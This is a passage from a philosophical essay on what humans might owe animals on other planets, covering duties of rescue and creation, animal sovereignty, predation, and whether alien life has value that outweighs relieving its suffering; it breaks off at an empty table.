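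Loyalty might instead extend to all life on Earth, since it has a common ancestor. Tapeworms would then count as our relatives, yet few people would put a tapeworm ahead of an unrelated animal in pain. This loyalty would also favour the animals on the seeded planet over those on the untouched one, even if both looked and suffered alike, because the former descended from a microbe that lived billions of years earlier.

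Pearce admits that "ecological charity" feels as if it should begin at home, but suspects that the feeling reflects the limits of human psychology. A better reason to start at home is that animals on Earth are cheaper to reach and much better understood. That reason would no longer apply if people had already done what they could for those animals.

### What creators owe

O'Brien's case against seeding planets relies partly on the duties of creators. In *Beneficence, Non-Identity, and Responsibility*, O'Brien (2021) sets out three conditions for people to be responsible for what happens to animals. They must have helped cause it, they must have been able to foresee it, and the animals must be unable to bear moral responsibility themselves. The people who took rabbits to Australia to hunt them met these conditions, so in his view they were responsible for the rabbits' hunger and disease as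 well as the damage the rabbits did. He argues that someone who deliberately creates an animal owes it a reasonable chance of a life worth living. This is a duty of justice, which he considers stricter than a duty of kindness, and he extends responsibility to later generations.

The people who seeded a planet would therefore have a strong duty to its animals, but not to animals in a native biosphere. The table shows how the views apply to the four cases.

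| Case | Distance and origin don't matter | Nearness strengthens the duty | Duty depends on causing vulnerability | Creators owe care | Kin come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched planet | Duty, within limits of cost | Weaker duty | No duty, but help allowed | Doesn't apply | Low priority |
| Seeded planet | Duty, within limits of cost | Weaker, unless equipment is there | Duty | Strict duty | Higher priority if all Earth life counts as kin |
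| Mined planet | Duty, within limits of cost | Stronger near the machines | Duty to animals the mining affects | Doesn't apply to the original animals | Low priority, but no needless harm |
| Drowning beside a probe | Duty, since help is cheap | Strong duty | No duty, but help allowed | Doesn't apply | Help if nothing closer to home needs the probe |

Intervening in a native biosphere could change what visitors owe its animals. O'Brien imagines an island of plant-eaters whose young mostly starve. People use gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, to halve the number of young, and about half as many starve. But the intervention also changes which animals are born, so after a few generations none of the animals on the island, including those that still starve, would have existed without it. O'Brien argues that the people responsible now owe it to those animals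 to try to feed them and make their lives worth living. On this view, visitors who intervened on another planet would acquire some of the duties of creators, even if they began as innocent strangers.

The argument may prove too much. A probe that startled one herd could change when its members mated and therefore which young were born, and over many generations the effects could spread across the planet. The probe's owners would then have duties to a vast population because they had once frightened a few animals. O'Brien considers a similar objection about government policies, which also affect who is born. He replies that many other people share in causing those births, that most human lives are worth living, and that other moral agents cause many of the harms people suffer. None of these replies applies to the startled herd. Either a careless landing is far more serious than it seems, or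 changing which animals exist isn't enough to make someone responsible for their lives. In a related case involving a human child, O'Brien says only that it is "at least plausible" that such duties arise.

### Doing nothing after arrival

If a probe has a winch and spare power, its operators need a reason to leave animals drowning in a flood, because they know what will happen and can prevent it. People who can't reach the animals need no such reason. Pearce compares those who stay out of the way to absentee landlords and writes that "inaction can be culpable too". The operators' choice to leave the animals in the water is neutral only in the limited sense that it doesn't cause the flood.

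Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it. The paper summarised by Faunalytics argues that this distinction doesn't rule out intervening when the problem is severe and intervention is more likely to help than to harm. Suppose that causing a death counts ten times as much as failing to prevent one. A rescue that saves 1,000 animals and kills 50 others is still worth carrying out, because the 50 deaths count as 500. If it killed 200, those deaths would count as 2,000 and the rescue would not be justified.

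Even pulling an animal out of the water can lead to harm to others. O'Brien compares a drowning monkey that will never harm another animal with a drowning fox that will go on to kill many. He thinks people must save the monkey if it is easy. In his view, anyone who saves the fox becomes responsible for its later victims, and would have to keep it in captivity and feed it synthetic food to protect them. That may be such a burden that saving the fox is no longer a duty. He also counts animals as harmful if they have large numbers of young and leave them to die, so a grazer that looks harmless might raise the same problem as the fox. The probe's operators might not know which kind of animal they were rescuing.

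If arriving creates the duty, people have an incentive to stay away, or to send mining machines without cameras. Kamm's view gives them some of this incentive, because the duty is weaker when their equipment isn't nearby. On Singer's view, staying away does much less to reduce the duty, since people who can help without unreasonable sacrifice have a duty to do so before they set out.

### How much the duty can ask, and of whom

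The more demanding principle in Singer's essay requires people to keep giving until giving more would cause them as much suffering as it prevents. The milder one requires them only to prevent very bad things when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. In his essay on aliens, he limits the duty to a "reasonable use of our resources". *Give Till It Hurts?*, a philosophical paper on aid, observes that most thoughtful people reject both the extreme demand and the idea that obligations to help are weak and easily met.

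The difference is enormous when helping one planet could take millennia. Suppose this takes 1% of the human economy's output for 10,000 years, or 100 years' worth of output in total. If the work prevented all 19 quadrillion years of suffering that O'Brien's measure gives for an Earth-like planet, each year's worth of output would prevent about 190 trillion years of suffering. The demanding principle would almost certainly require people to pay this cost, and then to do the same for the next planet. If the galaxy had 3 million planets with animals, helping them all at once would take 30,000 times the economy's entire output. Self-copying probes could cut the cost drastically, but people at home would have little control over them.

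The milder principle requires much less. Operators would still have to save drowning animals if they could do so safely with equipment already on site. The principle could also require a rich society to pay for research, but not to give up its schools and hospitals for the sake of a planet it might fail to help.

*Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001), a University of Toronto dissertation, distinguishes a perfect duty to rescue from an imperfect duty to help the needy. A perfect duty requires a particular act, such as pulling a child out of a pond. An imperfect duty requires people to take helping seriously but leaves them some choice about whom they help, when and how much. The animals beside the probe would fall under the duty to rescue, at least for the probe's operators. A whole planet of hungry animals would fall under the duty to help, which suits institutions better than individuals.

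Katz (2025), in *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management*, describes a similar division on Earth. For most people, a duty to wild animals means supporting research, whereas wildlife managers already make decisions that shape animals' lives. A ship's crew or the controllers of a mining fleet would be like the managers. Individuals at home could support institutions that fund research or set rules for missions, but no one could expect any of them to relieve a planet's suffering alone.

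Singer denies that the presence of other possible helpers reduces anyone's obligation, but he adds that people who know that others have given enough don't need to give more. A generation that leaves the work to its richer descendants can't know that those descendants will do it. Waiting may still be wise if it makes the help safer or more effective, but it doesn't help the animals that die in the meantime.

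Starting too early is also risky. Pearce concedes that a cosmic rescue mission would need more political and social cohesion over time than any society could organise today. O'Brien warns that once people begin intervening systematically in nature, it may no longer be permissible to stop. A generation that began a 10,000-year programme would commit hundreds of later generations that had no say in it. If they abandoned the work, animals that had come to depend on it could be left worse off than before. An institution that can't sustain such a programme has a strong reason not to start it, though it could still help in ways that need no upkeep.

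## Would intervention wrong the animals it is meant to help?

People who accept a duty to help alien animals could still wrong them in carrying it out. A gazelle in a pen with a full trough is safe from lions and hunger, but it can't migrate or choose its company. Some philosophers object that large-scale help would take away wild animals' control over their own lives. Others object that it would stop the animals from living the kind of life that is good for them. Both objections apply even if the help reduces suffering as planned.

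### Wild animals as sovereign communities

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka apply ideas about citizenship to animals. They argue that domesticated animals should count as members of human society, with a claim to protection and medical care, while wild animals should count as sovereign communities with a right to their own territory. In their view, people should no more take over that territory than they should a foreign country.

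The word "sovereign" may seem odd here, since wild animals have no sovereigns to hold such authority (Papadopoulos, 2022), and a lion and a gazelle hardly seem to belong to one community. Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013) had already answered this kind of objection in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*. They say sovereignty is a tool for protecting certain interests against conquest, colonization and foreign rule, rather than a reward for being well organised. The lion and the gazelle depend on the same grassland, so both are better off if outsiders can't plough it up. Donaldson and Kymlicka would therefore give sovereignty to whole habitats, including all the species in them.

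They also consider wild animals competent to run their own lives. Predators and food shortages are challenges that animals have evolved to meet, so they don't show that a community needs outsiders to take charge. On this account, people may still

- help individual animals in passing, for example by distracting a predator that is about to strike;
- help a community through a disaster that overwhelms it, such as a plague that threatens to wipe out the whole ecosystem, if the help restores the conditions the animals are adapted to;
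- repair damage that people have caused.

On Donaldson and Kymlicka's view, humans may not abolish predation or change which animals eat which. Horta (2013) argues in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature* that this limit is so strict that they would oppose giving a starving population both food and contraceptives, even if this did no harm and prevented the next famine.

Donaldson and Kymlicka oppose ending predation mainly because it would turn nature into a zoo. To stop falcons from eating songbirds, people would have to keep the birds apart, find the falcons other food and control the songbirds' breeding. Many wild animals resist captivity even after years of it. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that people may briefly override an animal's wishes, as a parent does with a child who is afraid of an injection, but an animal under permanent management would never get its freedom back.

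### Communities in which almost all the young die

Horta thinks this view of competence confuses populations with the animals in them. A cod population can persist for thousands of years while almost every cod dies soon after hatching, and any suffering is felt by the individual cod. If a country lost nearly all its children, outsiders would call it a failed state and want to do more than restore the previous year's conditions. Horta writes that wild animals are "in a permanent state of humanitarian catastrophe", with no better past to return to.

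He also finds the opposition to dependence inconsistent. *Zoopolis* accepts that a dog can live well while depending on people, so dependence can't be bad in itself. The book compares interference in wild communities to the Nazi invasion of Poland, but rescuers would not be trying to benefit themselves at the animals' expense, as the Nazis did at the Poles' expense.

In reply, Donaldson and Kymlicka concede that many members of high-fecundity species have little chance of a free and flourishing life, but they think that saving these animals would destroy the freedom of others that can live well. They add that sovereignty benefits even the young that are doomed to die, because it protects them from being killed by bulldozers, which would harm them too. On failed states, they point out that murder rates in some countries are almost a hundred times those in others, yet nobody would let Japan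 govern Honduras to make Hondurans safer.

The Honduran comparison doesn't help much, because murder kills a small share of people even in very violent countries, while nearly every cod dies young. The point about freedom is stronger. If people could help the young only by confining all the animals, the adults' freedom would be a good reason not to. It would be a much weaker reason against a method that left the adults free, such as reducing the number of eggs they lay, though Donaldson and Kymlicka think sterilising animals violates their bodily integrity.

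Milburn (2016), in *Nonhuman animals and sovereignty*, extends the comparison with human states by imagining a country where marauders eventually kill most of the farmers, but enough farmers survive to raise the next generation. Nobody would say that these farmers were coping, so it is hard to see why we should say it of rabbits on an island of stoats. Donaldson and Kymlicka have replied that human societies kill billions of animals and nobody calls them failed states, that the marauders, unlike stoats, kill their own species, and that stoats have to kill to live. Milburn answers that human societies can learn to stop, whereas animal communities have never had any control over their violence. He adds that people who reject discrimination by species can't put so much weight on whether killer and victim belong to the same species.

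He thinks routine help could be respectful if it wasn't a cover for settlement and disrupted the animals' lives as little as possible, but he doesn't conclude that people should take over. He also thinks individual animals' rights may be a better limit on intervention than sovereignty. A person who shoots a wolf to save a deer violates the wolf's rights, whereas the wolf can't violate the deer's rights because it can't understand right and wrong.

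### Predation and a flourishing life

Everett (2001), in *Environmental Ethics, Animal Welfarism, and the Problem of Predation*, argues that caring about animal welfare doesn't commit people to protecting rabbits from foxes. Horta links her work to the argument that a creature flourishes according to its own nature. Predators helped to make deer what they are, so according to this argument, protecting deer from predators would stop them from flourishing as deer.

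This is plausible for running, hiding and keeping watch, which a deer in a small pen would have no chance to do. It isn't plausible for being caught and killed. *Zoopolis* itself rejects the idea that a deer fulfils its nature when a wolf eats it alive. The argument also doesn't count against slow change. If deer without predators evolved over thousands of generations into calmer animals, those animals would flourish according to their own nature.

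The political theorist David Schlosberg goes further than Everett. According to Cripps's *Saving the Polar Bear, Saving the World* (2010), Schlosberg holds that becoming food is itself a way of flourishing for some creatures. That may make sense if the ecosystem is what flourishes, but it doesn't show that the gazelle benefits from being eaten.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, also starts from the characteristic life of each species, but she wants to limit predation. Her capabilities approach holds that justice requires giving each sentient creature a real chance to do what matters in a life of its kind, such as staying healthy, moving freely, forming attachments and playing. She insists that people can't learn what matters just by observing how animals live, because nature is often cruel, so they have to judge which of a creature's powers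 are good. A tiger's power to kill small animals isn't one of them, but a tiger that can never use its hunting skills suffers. The Bronx Zoo met this need by giving its tiger a large ball on a rope instead of a gazelle.

Over the next twenty years, Nussbaum became firmer in principle about predation but more cautious in practice. In 2003 she thought leaving wild animals alone might have been the most respectful course if people had not already interfered so much, yet she also called for "the gradual supplanting of the natural by the just". Cripps reports that in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) she argued that people could be justified in protecting the gazelle from the tiger, and in controlling populations painlessly, if this didn't do individual animals more harm than good.

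By the time of *Justice for Animals* (2023), Nussbaum denied that being eaten is any part of a prey animal's form of life. In an essay for The New York Review of Books, adapted from the book, she compares the opposite view to calling rape the destiny of women. Her point is that something can happen to a creature very often without being part of what its life is for. But she also warns that trying to stop predation on a large scale would very likely be disastrous, because nobody knows how the numbers of each species would change. She finds McMahan's idea of engineering predation out of existence disrespectful to predators. For now, she would guard nests, fence cats and rats out of bird sanctuaries and end tourist trips to watch predators hunt.

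Nussbaum also rejects the division between animal citizens and animal foreigners. In *Response to Alasdair Cochrane*, a set of replies to critics of the book, she counts every sentient animal as a citizen with enforceable rights.

### Competence when nobody understands the life cycle

A planet that nothing from Earth has entered is in one respect an easy case for sovereignty, because its border is obvious. Its animals have the same interest in keeping out miners and settlers as animals on a reef or a prairie. Competence is harder to judge. Any biosphere a probe finds will have survived until then, so its populations will look competent whether most of their members thrive or starve.

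Horta's standard requires visitors to follow individual animals, but they might misunderstand what they saw. Pacific salmon die in large numbers soon after spawning. A visitor to Earth might mistake this for an epidemic, or a chrysalis for a diseased caterpillar. The mistake would matter a great deal on Donaldson and Kymlicka's account, because people may stop a plague that overwhelms a community but may not abolish a normal stage of life. Visitors might have to watch several generations to tell one from the other.

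The animals' experience is a better reason to defer to them than the survival of their populations. An adult animal has found water and avoided poison in a place where a visitor would not know how to do either. But this reason lasts only as long as the visitor's ignorance. Nussbaum points out in her essay that people have largely learned what children and pets need, and they might learn what alien grazers need after long study.

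Part of her case for intervention doesn't apply to such a planet. She argues that people can't leave wild animals alone on Earth because they already control every habitat. People control no habitats on an untouched planet, so her 2003 remark suggests that they should keep out. She adds that people who monitor and control a habitat would be callous to let its animals starve, even if they hadn't caused the famine. The owners of a probe that only watches would monitor a habitat without controlling it, and it is unclear what she would require of them.

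### A good life for an unfamiliar animal

Zookeepers could tell that the ball suited the tiger because they knew how a frustrated tiger behaves. On another planet, visitors would first have to learn what frustration looks like. They would then have to judge which of an animal's powers were good, with only lives on Earth for comparison. Nussbaum adapted her list of capabilities, which includes play and attachment to others, from one she drew up for humans. A solitary alien that never plays might not be deprived of anything. She treats the list as open to revision, but humans would still decide what to revise.

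Some judgements need much less knowledge. If grazers repeatedly give up food to escape something, being caught by it is very unlikely to be good for them. Visitors could be confident of that long before they knew whether grazers need company. They would therefore be better able to relieve a particular harm than to provide a whole good life.

### One subject or many

All these accounts concern individuals, but on another planet it might not be obvious what counts as one. Suppose 10,000 finger-sized bodies forage together, share their food and die within hours of being separated. A storm that destroys 100 of them kills 100 animals if each body feels for itself, but injures only one, perhaps slightly, if a single mind is spread across the whole swarm.

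Cooperation can't show whether a group of bodies shares one mind or has many. According to an article for GLOBALCIT, pods, flocks and herds make decisions collectively. But a herd that decides together where to go still has many minds. Injuries might be more informative. If a hurt body guards its wound and stops eating while the rest carry on as before, that body probably has feelings of its own.

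It can be unclear when an organism has died, too. Nussbaum remarks in her replies that it is hard to say when a tree dies, because a cutting can live on elsewhere. This matters little for trees, which she thinks feel nothing, but it could matter more for an alien animal that could regrow from a fragment, since that animal might feel a great deal.

An animal with several life stages raises a similar problem over time. Some moths still avoid a smell they learned to avoid as caterpillars, so part of the caterpillar's mind evidently survives metamorphosis. If nothing carried over between stages, a larva that died would lose only the rest of its life as a larva. The stages may also live in different places. *Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy* describes a later proposal by Donaldson and Kymlicka for two overlapping kinds of political community, one based on shared social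 life and the other on shared territory. A creature that hatches in a lake and breeds in the hills would have a stake in both territories, so protecting only the lake would not be enough.

### Young that die before their lives begin

Johannsen cites a study of wall lizards in a French cemetery. Of 570 eggs, 194 produced lizards that lived to age one, and 48 produced lizards that lived to two, when the species matures. Some eggs never hatched, but most of the lizards that did hatch died before they could lead anything like the characteristic life of a wall lizard.

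Horta infers that autonomy and flourishing can't be reasons against helping animals that die shortly after birth, because those animals have neither. But helpers can't enable every hatchling to reach adulthood. They can only ease some of the deaths or reduce the number of births. Nussbaum's approach allows for smaller broods, because on her view having more animals isn't important in itself.

Her earlier and later work differ on whether an early death is itself a harm. In 2003 she held that all animals are entitled to go on living, whether or not they have a conscious interest in doing so. In her later replies to critics, she holds that death harms a creature only when it interrupts projects that extend over time. A painless death in the course of a decent life therefore does not harm a fish that lives in the moment. If alien larvae also live in the moment, the later view suggests that visitors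 should worry more about the week a larva spends starving than about the years of life it will miss.

### The grazer and its larvae

Suppose a probe finds a grazing animal full of worms, which are its young. Over eight months, the worms eat its muscles and then its organs, while the grazer, which can clearly suffer, limps, weakens and dies. The surviving worms crawl out, grow legs and begin to graze. Every grazer that breeds dies this way.

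Visitors who arrived in the third month would think the grazers were diseased. On Donaldson and Kymlicka's account, they may treat one sick grazer but may not rid the planet of the worm, because the animals are adapted to a parasite that has always been there. In this case that restraint would save the grazers, since eradicating the worm would wipe them out within a generation.

Once the visitors understood the life cycle, they would have reason to hesitate over helping even one animal. Killing the worms would spare a parent months of pain but destroy her brood. If the worms can feel, Milburn's reasoning counts against killing them, because they have a right not to be killed and do the parent no wrong by eating her. Nussbaum would also want to know whether they are sentient. In a published reply to a reader of The New York Review of Books, she says that killing tsetse flies to save sentient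 animals is not a tragic choice, because she believes that insects aren't sentient. But judgments about sentience can change. In 2003 she wrote that crustaceans and molluscs, which include crabs and octopuses, appeared to have little or no sentience. Even if the worms felt nothing, removing them would take away the parent's only chance to reproduce.

Everett's point about natures is more persuasive for this grazer than for a gazelle. A gazelle does nothing to get caught, but the grazer might seek out food that her larvae need or lie still to keep them warm, as an octopus mother stops eating while she guards her eggs. Feeding her young with her body would then be part of how she lives, though her pain need not be. Nussbaum's treatment of the tiger suggests describing the valuable capability as raising young, rather than as being eaten alive, and looking for a way to have the first without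 the second. Visitors might numb the grazer or find the larvae something else to eat.

Horta would probably go further. He sees no moral reason to preserve a food cycle that causes suffering, so he would have every reason to favour the change if all the larvae could grow up on plants instead. Donaldson and Kymlicka would object to altering the whole species, but they could accept numbing a grazer that the visitors came across. So could the others, if the pain serves no purpose. Numbing her would do harm if the pain makes her lie down and she would otherwise walk until she and her larvae died.

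### Takeover and relief

These objections are strongest against a wholesale takeover, in which managers separate predators from prey, feed every animal, decide which ones breed and continue indefinitely despite the animals' resistance. They are compatible with help that addresses a particular harm and then leaves the animals to live their own lives, such as rescuing them from a flood, treating a genuine outbreak or numbing a grazer. Horta wants much more in the long run, but for now he too recommends vaccination, feeding, rescue and research. Katz weighs respect for autonomy alongside justice, doing good and avoiding harm, and still concludes that there is a duty to reduce wild animals' suffering.

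It is harder to say whether genetic changes would wrong the animals. Johannsen argues that gene editing may one day let people help wild animals without perpetually interfering with their liberties. Donaldson and Kymlicka's objection to disrupting animals' ways of life would still apply to a change that spread through a whole population, but their comparison with a zoo would not, because the animals would remain free.

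## Does alien life have a value that counts against changing it?

Suppose a probe finds herds of grazers that carry a parasitic worm, which causes them months of pain. This time the worms are a separate species, not the grazers' young. The visitors have a drug that would wipe out the worms and leave the grazers to live as before. Some philosophers would still count this as a loss, because a form of life that evolved nowhere else would be gone forever.

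They disagree about what has this value. It might be individual organisms, species, ecosystems, or the natural processes that produce them. It might also be the fact that life on the planet arose separately from life on Earth. The drug would kill billions of worms and end one species, but the planet's other life would still descend from that separate origin.

### Who or what counts

*The Moral Status of Extraterrestrial Life* (Persson, 2012) applies four positions from ethics on Earth to alien life.

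On a human-centred view, only people have moral status, meaning only their interests count for their own sake. Its defenders usually point to something they think only people have, such as reason, language or membership of a society with mutual obligations. A clever alien might have these too, but a grazer wouldn't, so visitors could treat grazers and worms as they liked unless other people objected.

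On a sentience-centred view, the grazer counts, and so does the worm if it can feel, regardless of their ancestry or chemistry. Persson finds this view the most plausible of the four, because he takes ethics to be about acts that affect others in ways that matter to them, and nothing matters to a being without experiences. Most writers on the ethics of alien life also limit moral status to sentient beings, according to *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026).

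Biocentrism is the view that living things have value in themselves, whether or not they are sentient. Biocentrists usually argue that even a microbe pursues goals, such as growth. Persson replies that moving in a certain direction is different from caring where one ends up. Biocentrists also have to explain how anyone may eat or wash their hands, since both kill living things. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell accepted that nobody could fully follow the principle, but Persson thinks a principle that nobody can follow isn't an ethical principle. Other biocentrists rank living things, or let sentience decide when two lives conflict. Either approach would favour the grazer over a worm that feels nothing.

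Ecocentrists extend moral status to species and ecosystems. They generally allow people to kill individuals if the species survives, so they might let the visitors treat some herds but not eradicate the worm. But the land ethic, a branch of ecocentrism, bases duties on the kinship and shared community of life on Earth. Alien organisms have no part in either, so they have no moral status under the land ethic.

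Something can also have value without having moral status. Persson's example is an antique vase that a family treasures for its own sake, though nothing matters to the vase. He calls this end value and expects many people to find it in alien microbes. End value is a good reason to protect the microbes, but it depends on people caring about them. On a planet with sentient animals, we have to weigh those people's wishes against the animals' own interests. Persson compares a bull's interest in not being slaughtered with the audience's interest in watching, which other entertainment could satisfy. People who love the idea of an untouched planet have a more serious interest than that audience, but a grazing animal in agony still has far more at stake.

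### Rolston on nature's projects

Other philosophers think nature has value whether or not anyone cares about it. In *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System*, Rolston (1986) called for an environmental philosophy that covers the solar system as well as Earth. He sees nature as an inventive system in which diversity, order and value appear spontaneously. In a passage that Sivula quotes, he describes both a jumping spider and Jupiter as projects of nature, and accuses people who value Earth but disvalue Jupiter of "Earth chauvinism".

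*The preservation of natural value in the solar system* lists six kinds of place that people ought to preserve: places that deserve a proper name, places of exotic extremes, and places with historical interest, creative potential, aesthetic properties or transformative value. A planet with its own animals would probably qualify in several of these ways. Most of these qualities would survive extensive efforts to help the animals. Vaccinating grazing animals, for example, wouldn't change the beauty of a canyon or the age of a fossil bed. Creative potential is easier to damage, because Rolston admires natural invention that nobody directs. If visitors chose which traits spread through the herds, they would be directing some of that invention.

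*Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) describes a related view, planetocentric ethics, on which planets deserve protection in proportion to their uniqueness. This view might limit large-scale transformation without ruling out exploration.

A planet that has only microbes might matter because of what could evolve there. Gros (2019), in *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ*, remarks that people feel no guilt about killing billions of bacteria when they brush their teeth, but may value the future evolution of alien microbes. This seems reasonable, though the microbes' descendants could include animals that suffer. Someone who protects the microbes for the sake of those descendants has to count their suffering as well as their existence.

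### McKay on a second genesis

The NASA scientist Chris McKay gives special weight to an independent origin of life, which he calls a second genesis. In his view, if microbes on Mars were related to life on Earth, they would have no stronger claim than similar microbes here. But according to SpaceDaily, he holds that if they arose separately, they would have the same moral weight as all the species on Earth together.

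The comparison makes most sense when everything on a planet goes extinct. If the last Martian microbes died, a whole tree of life would end, much as if every descendant of Earth's first cells had died. Eradicating one parasite would remove only one species from that tree. Alien life's independent origin is therefore a strong reason not to wipe out a biosphere, but a much weaker reason not to cure its animals.

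McKay doesn't argue for leaving alien life strictly alone, either. A profile from Santa Clara University reports that he would ideally let alien ecosystems develop on their own, but that if people get involved, he wants them to help the life there flourish. In a passage that appears in The Conversation, he writes that Martian life has rights, which give people an obligation "to assist it in obtaining global diversity and stability". A critic writing there calls this kind of position "Mariomania". Whether or not the criticism is fair, McKay is describing a duty to intervene, and someone who would warm a planet so that its microbes could spread can't object to helping its grazing animals merely because that would change the planet.

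### Intrinsic value and the capacity to enjoy it

In *Does extraterrestrial life have intrinsic value?*, the theologian Ted Peters (2018) argues that living creatures everywhere have intrinsic value because only life can experience and appreciate the good. He does not claim that nature itself defines what is good.

The argument is much stronger for grazers than for microbes. As far as anyone knows, a microbe appreciates nothing, so Peters would need a further reason to include it, perhaps that microbes can give rise to creatures that can appreciate things. His argument also gives visitors little reason to leave a sick grazer alone. If the grazer matters because it can experience good things, months of pain take away much of what Peters values.

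Cockell appeals to intuition by asking whether people would rather create a living planet or a lifeless one, and which they would destroy if they had to. Sivula reports that Cockell expects most people to create the living planet and destroy the lifeless one. They probably would, but the questions don't mention how the animals live. Some might answer differently if they learned that most of the animals starved within a week of birth. Cockell's choices also don't include the same living planet with less disease, which is what the visitors could offer.

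### What scientists could learn, and for how long

Alien life would have scientific value even if it had no intrinsic value. All known life on Earth shares an ancestor, so biologists can't tell which of its features are necessary for life and which are accidents of one history. A single independent example would help separate them. If it included animals, it could also show whether pleasure and pain evolve in similar ways on different planets.

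The value of alien life already affects space exploration. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states must avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds. The international Committee on Space Research publishes detailed guidelines that aim to protect any life long enough for scientists to find and study it. Persson, in *A Philosophical Outlook on Potential Conflicts*, says these guidelines treat alien life as valuable only as a source of knowledge. He argues that if it has any other value, it is hard to see why protection should stop once the research is finished. He also worries that if it has only scientific value, commercial interests will usually take priority.

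Munévar (2019), in *Science and Ethics in the Exploration of Mars*, accepts a limit of this kind. He holds that because Mars has scientific promise, people are obliged to disturb it as little as possible until their research is well advanced. The same rule would make sense for the grazers' planet, because once visitors had reduced the number of young in each brood, nobody could observe how the herds bred before.

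But the reason weakens as research goes on, because each further decade of watching the same disease teaches less than the one before. Scientists could also preserve much of the evidence by storing samples, recording behaviour and leaving one island untreated. Delay also allows more suffering. On O'Brien's measure, an Earth-like planet has about 19 million years of suffering every year, or 1.9 billion over a century of observation. The visitors would need to do much of the research before they could help safely. Once they had done it, keeping the grazers sick for science would be like leaving a dog untreated to observe an illness whose course is already well known.

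### From seeding planets to helping them

Most philosophers who weigh the value of life against suffering in space have written about directed panspermia, the seeding of lifeless planets with life. Sivula begins by adapting a well-known thought experiment in which the last person alive knows that all other life on Earth will die painlessly after her. She could save fragments of it with some effort, but doesn't bother. If her choice seems wrong even though it harms nobody, the existence of life apparently has value apart from people.

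Earth will stay habitable for only another 1 to 3.5 billion years, and life elsewhere could last much longer. Sivula argues that if life is valuable in itself and possibly rare, people have a duty to spread it unless stronger reasons oppose it. Because doing so could harm any native life and create enormous suffering, he concludes that people should not spread life for now. A pluralist, who thinks several kinds of thing have value, could reply that a galaxy with life is better even if it contains more suffering than happiness. Sivula thinks this will persuade only people who value life's existence very highly.

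In *Essays in space ethics*, Sivula (2025) still holds that seeding could be extremely good or extremely bad. He gives less weight to the objection that it would be unnatural than to the risks of causing suffering and interfering with native life.

Soryl and Sandberg contrast biocentrism with welfarism, the view that only the welfare of sentient beings has value in itself. Biocentrists have reason to seed planets, both to make life more abundant and to insure it against disaster on Earth. Welfarists fear that this could create astronomical suffering. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, a popular summary, Sandberg says that he and Soryl lean towards different views. But they agree on a temporary moratorium, because a launch may be irreversible, nobody can yet predict the results, and countries have no system for coordinating such decisions.

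A planet with a biosphere already has the value that biocentrists hope to create by seeding dead planets, as well as the suffering that welfarists fear. Nothing suffers on a dead planet while people postpone seeding it, but the grazers go on suffering if people delay helping them. A hasty intervention, however, could destroy something that nobody can replace.

*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* quotes another argument by Sivula, that it could be reckless to risk creating vast amounts of a "known bad", suffering, to promote a "plausible good" such as living organisms or ecosystems. This argument supports restraint in seeding planets with life, but on the grazers' planet it supports helping, because leaving the planet alone preserves the plausible good but lets the known bad continue. That holds only if visitors have good evidence that the grazers suffer and that the help would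 work, since otherwise they would be risking a plausible good for relief they could only hope for.

### How much suffering can the value of life outweigh?

Some people believe that no amount of biotic value, meaning the value of life apart from anyone's welfare, can make up for the worst agony. Biocentrists can answer that conservationists already accept some suffering for the sake of species, as when they poison rats on an island to save a rare bird. But the fact that many people make this trade doesn't show that they are right to. The birds themselves may also benefit, so the suffering may not be accepted for the sake of the species alone.

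*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* objects that it is presumptuous to decide that animals should come into existence for the sake of something other than their welfare. Biocentrists can reply that the value makes the universe better, whether or not it is good for the animals. But then the grazers suffer for a good that may benefit nobody, and the visitors would have to be very sure of it before they let the pain continue.

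It also matters whether biotic value builds up over time. Suppose someone thinks a biosphere's value is great enough to outweigh a trillion years of suffering. If that value is fixed, then at 19 million years of suffering per year, the suffering would exceed it after about 53,000 years. Biocentrists can reply that every extra year of life adds value too. Sivula distinguishes three views about extra life: that more is always better, that each addition is worth less than the last, and that additions make no difference. Applied to time, only the first view lets biotic value keep pace indefinitely with a steady rate of suffering.

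These comparisons treat the whole biosphere as if it were at stake, but most help would cost only part of its value. Let *V* be the biosphere's value apart from welfare and *D* the badness of the suffering in it. If an intervention removes a share *r* of the suffering and destroys a share *c* of the value, it is worth carrying out when

*rD* > *cV*

If treating disease removes 90% of the suffering and destroys 5% of the biotic value, it is justified unless *V* is at least 18 times *D*. Ending the biosphere would remove all the suffering and all the value, so it would be justified only if *D* were greater than *V*. A biocentrist who rates the biosphere's value at ten times the badness of its suffering should therefore reject ending it but support the treatment. Nobody can measure *V* and *D* on one scale, and the formula leaves out any pleasure that an intervention would add or destroy. But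 a rough judgement that a treatment would destroy little value and prevent a great deal of suffering is enough to decide some cases.

### Does being unique make a biosphere more valuable?

If something has intrinsic value because of what it is in itself, finding another example elsewhere shouldn't make it less valuable. But if astronomers discovered a million independent origins of life in a distant galaxy, people who protect planets in proportion to their uniqueness would protect the grazers' planet less, even though nothing about it had changed.

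Biocentrists could reply that diversity across the universe has value, so the second origin of life adds more value than the millionth would. They could also say that every biosphere is unique in its details, however common life is. That is true, but this uniqueness would protect every inhabited planet equally, so it can't explain why a second origin of life would be special.

Rarity has no effect on how much the grazers suffer, but it increases scientific value, and Persson expects many people to prize originality for its own sake. Rarity also makes mistakes worse, because people could not study or restore what they had destroyed.

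### Would a redesigned biosphere keep the value of its origin?

The philosopher Robert Elliot has argued against the view that engineers can restore the value of damaged nature. Sivula applies this argument to planets seeded with life, where an artificial origin might reduce the value of whatever evolved. But he would be surprised if people valued life on Earth less after learning that an ancient civilization had sent it here.

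Life in that example began artificially and then evolved naturally for billions of years, whereas life in a redesigned biosphere would have begun naturally and been altered later. Someone could therefore be untroubled by the discovery about Earth and still regret the redesign. Persson notes that ecocentrists tend to regard domesticated and zoo animals as artifacts. They might regard a grazer whose genes people had edited the same way.

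How much a change costs depends on where the value lies.

| Where the value lies | Treating sick grazers | Eradicating the worm | Editing grazers to have fewer young |
|---|---|---|---|
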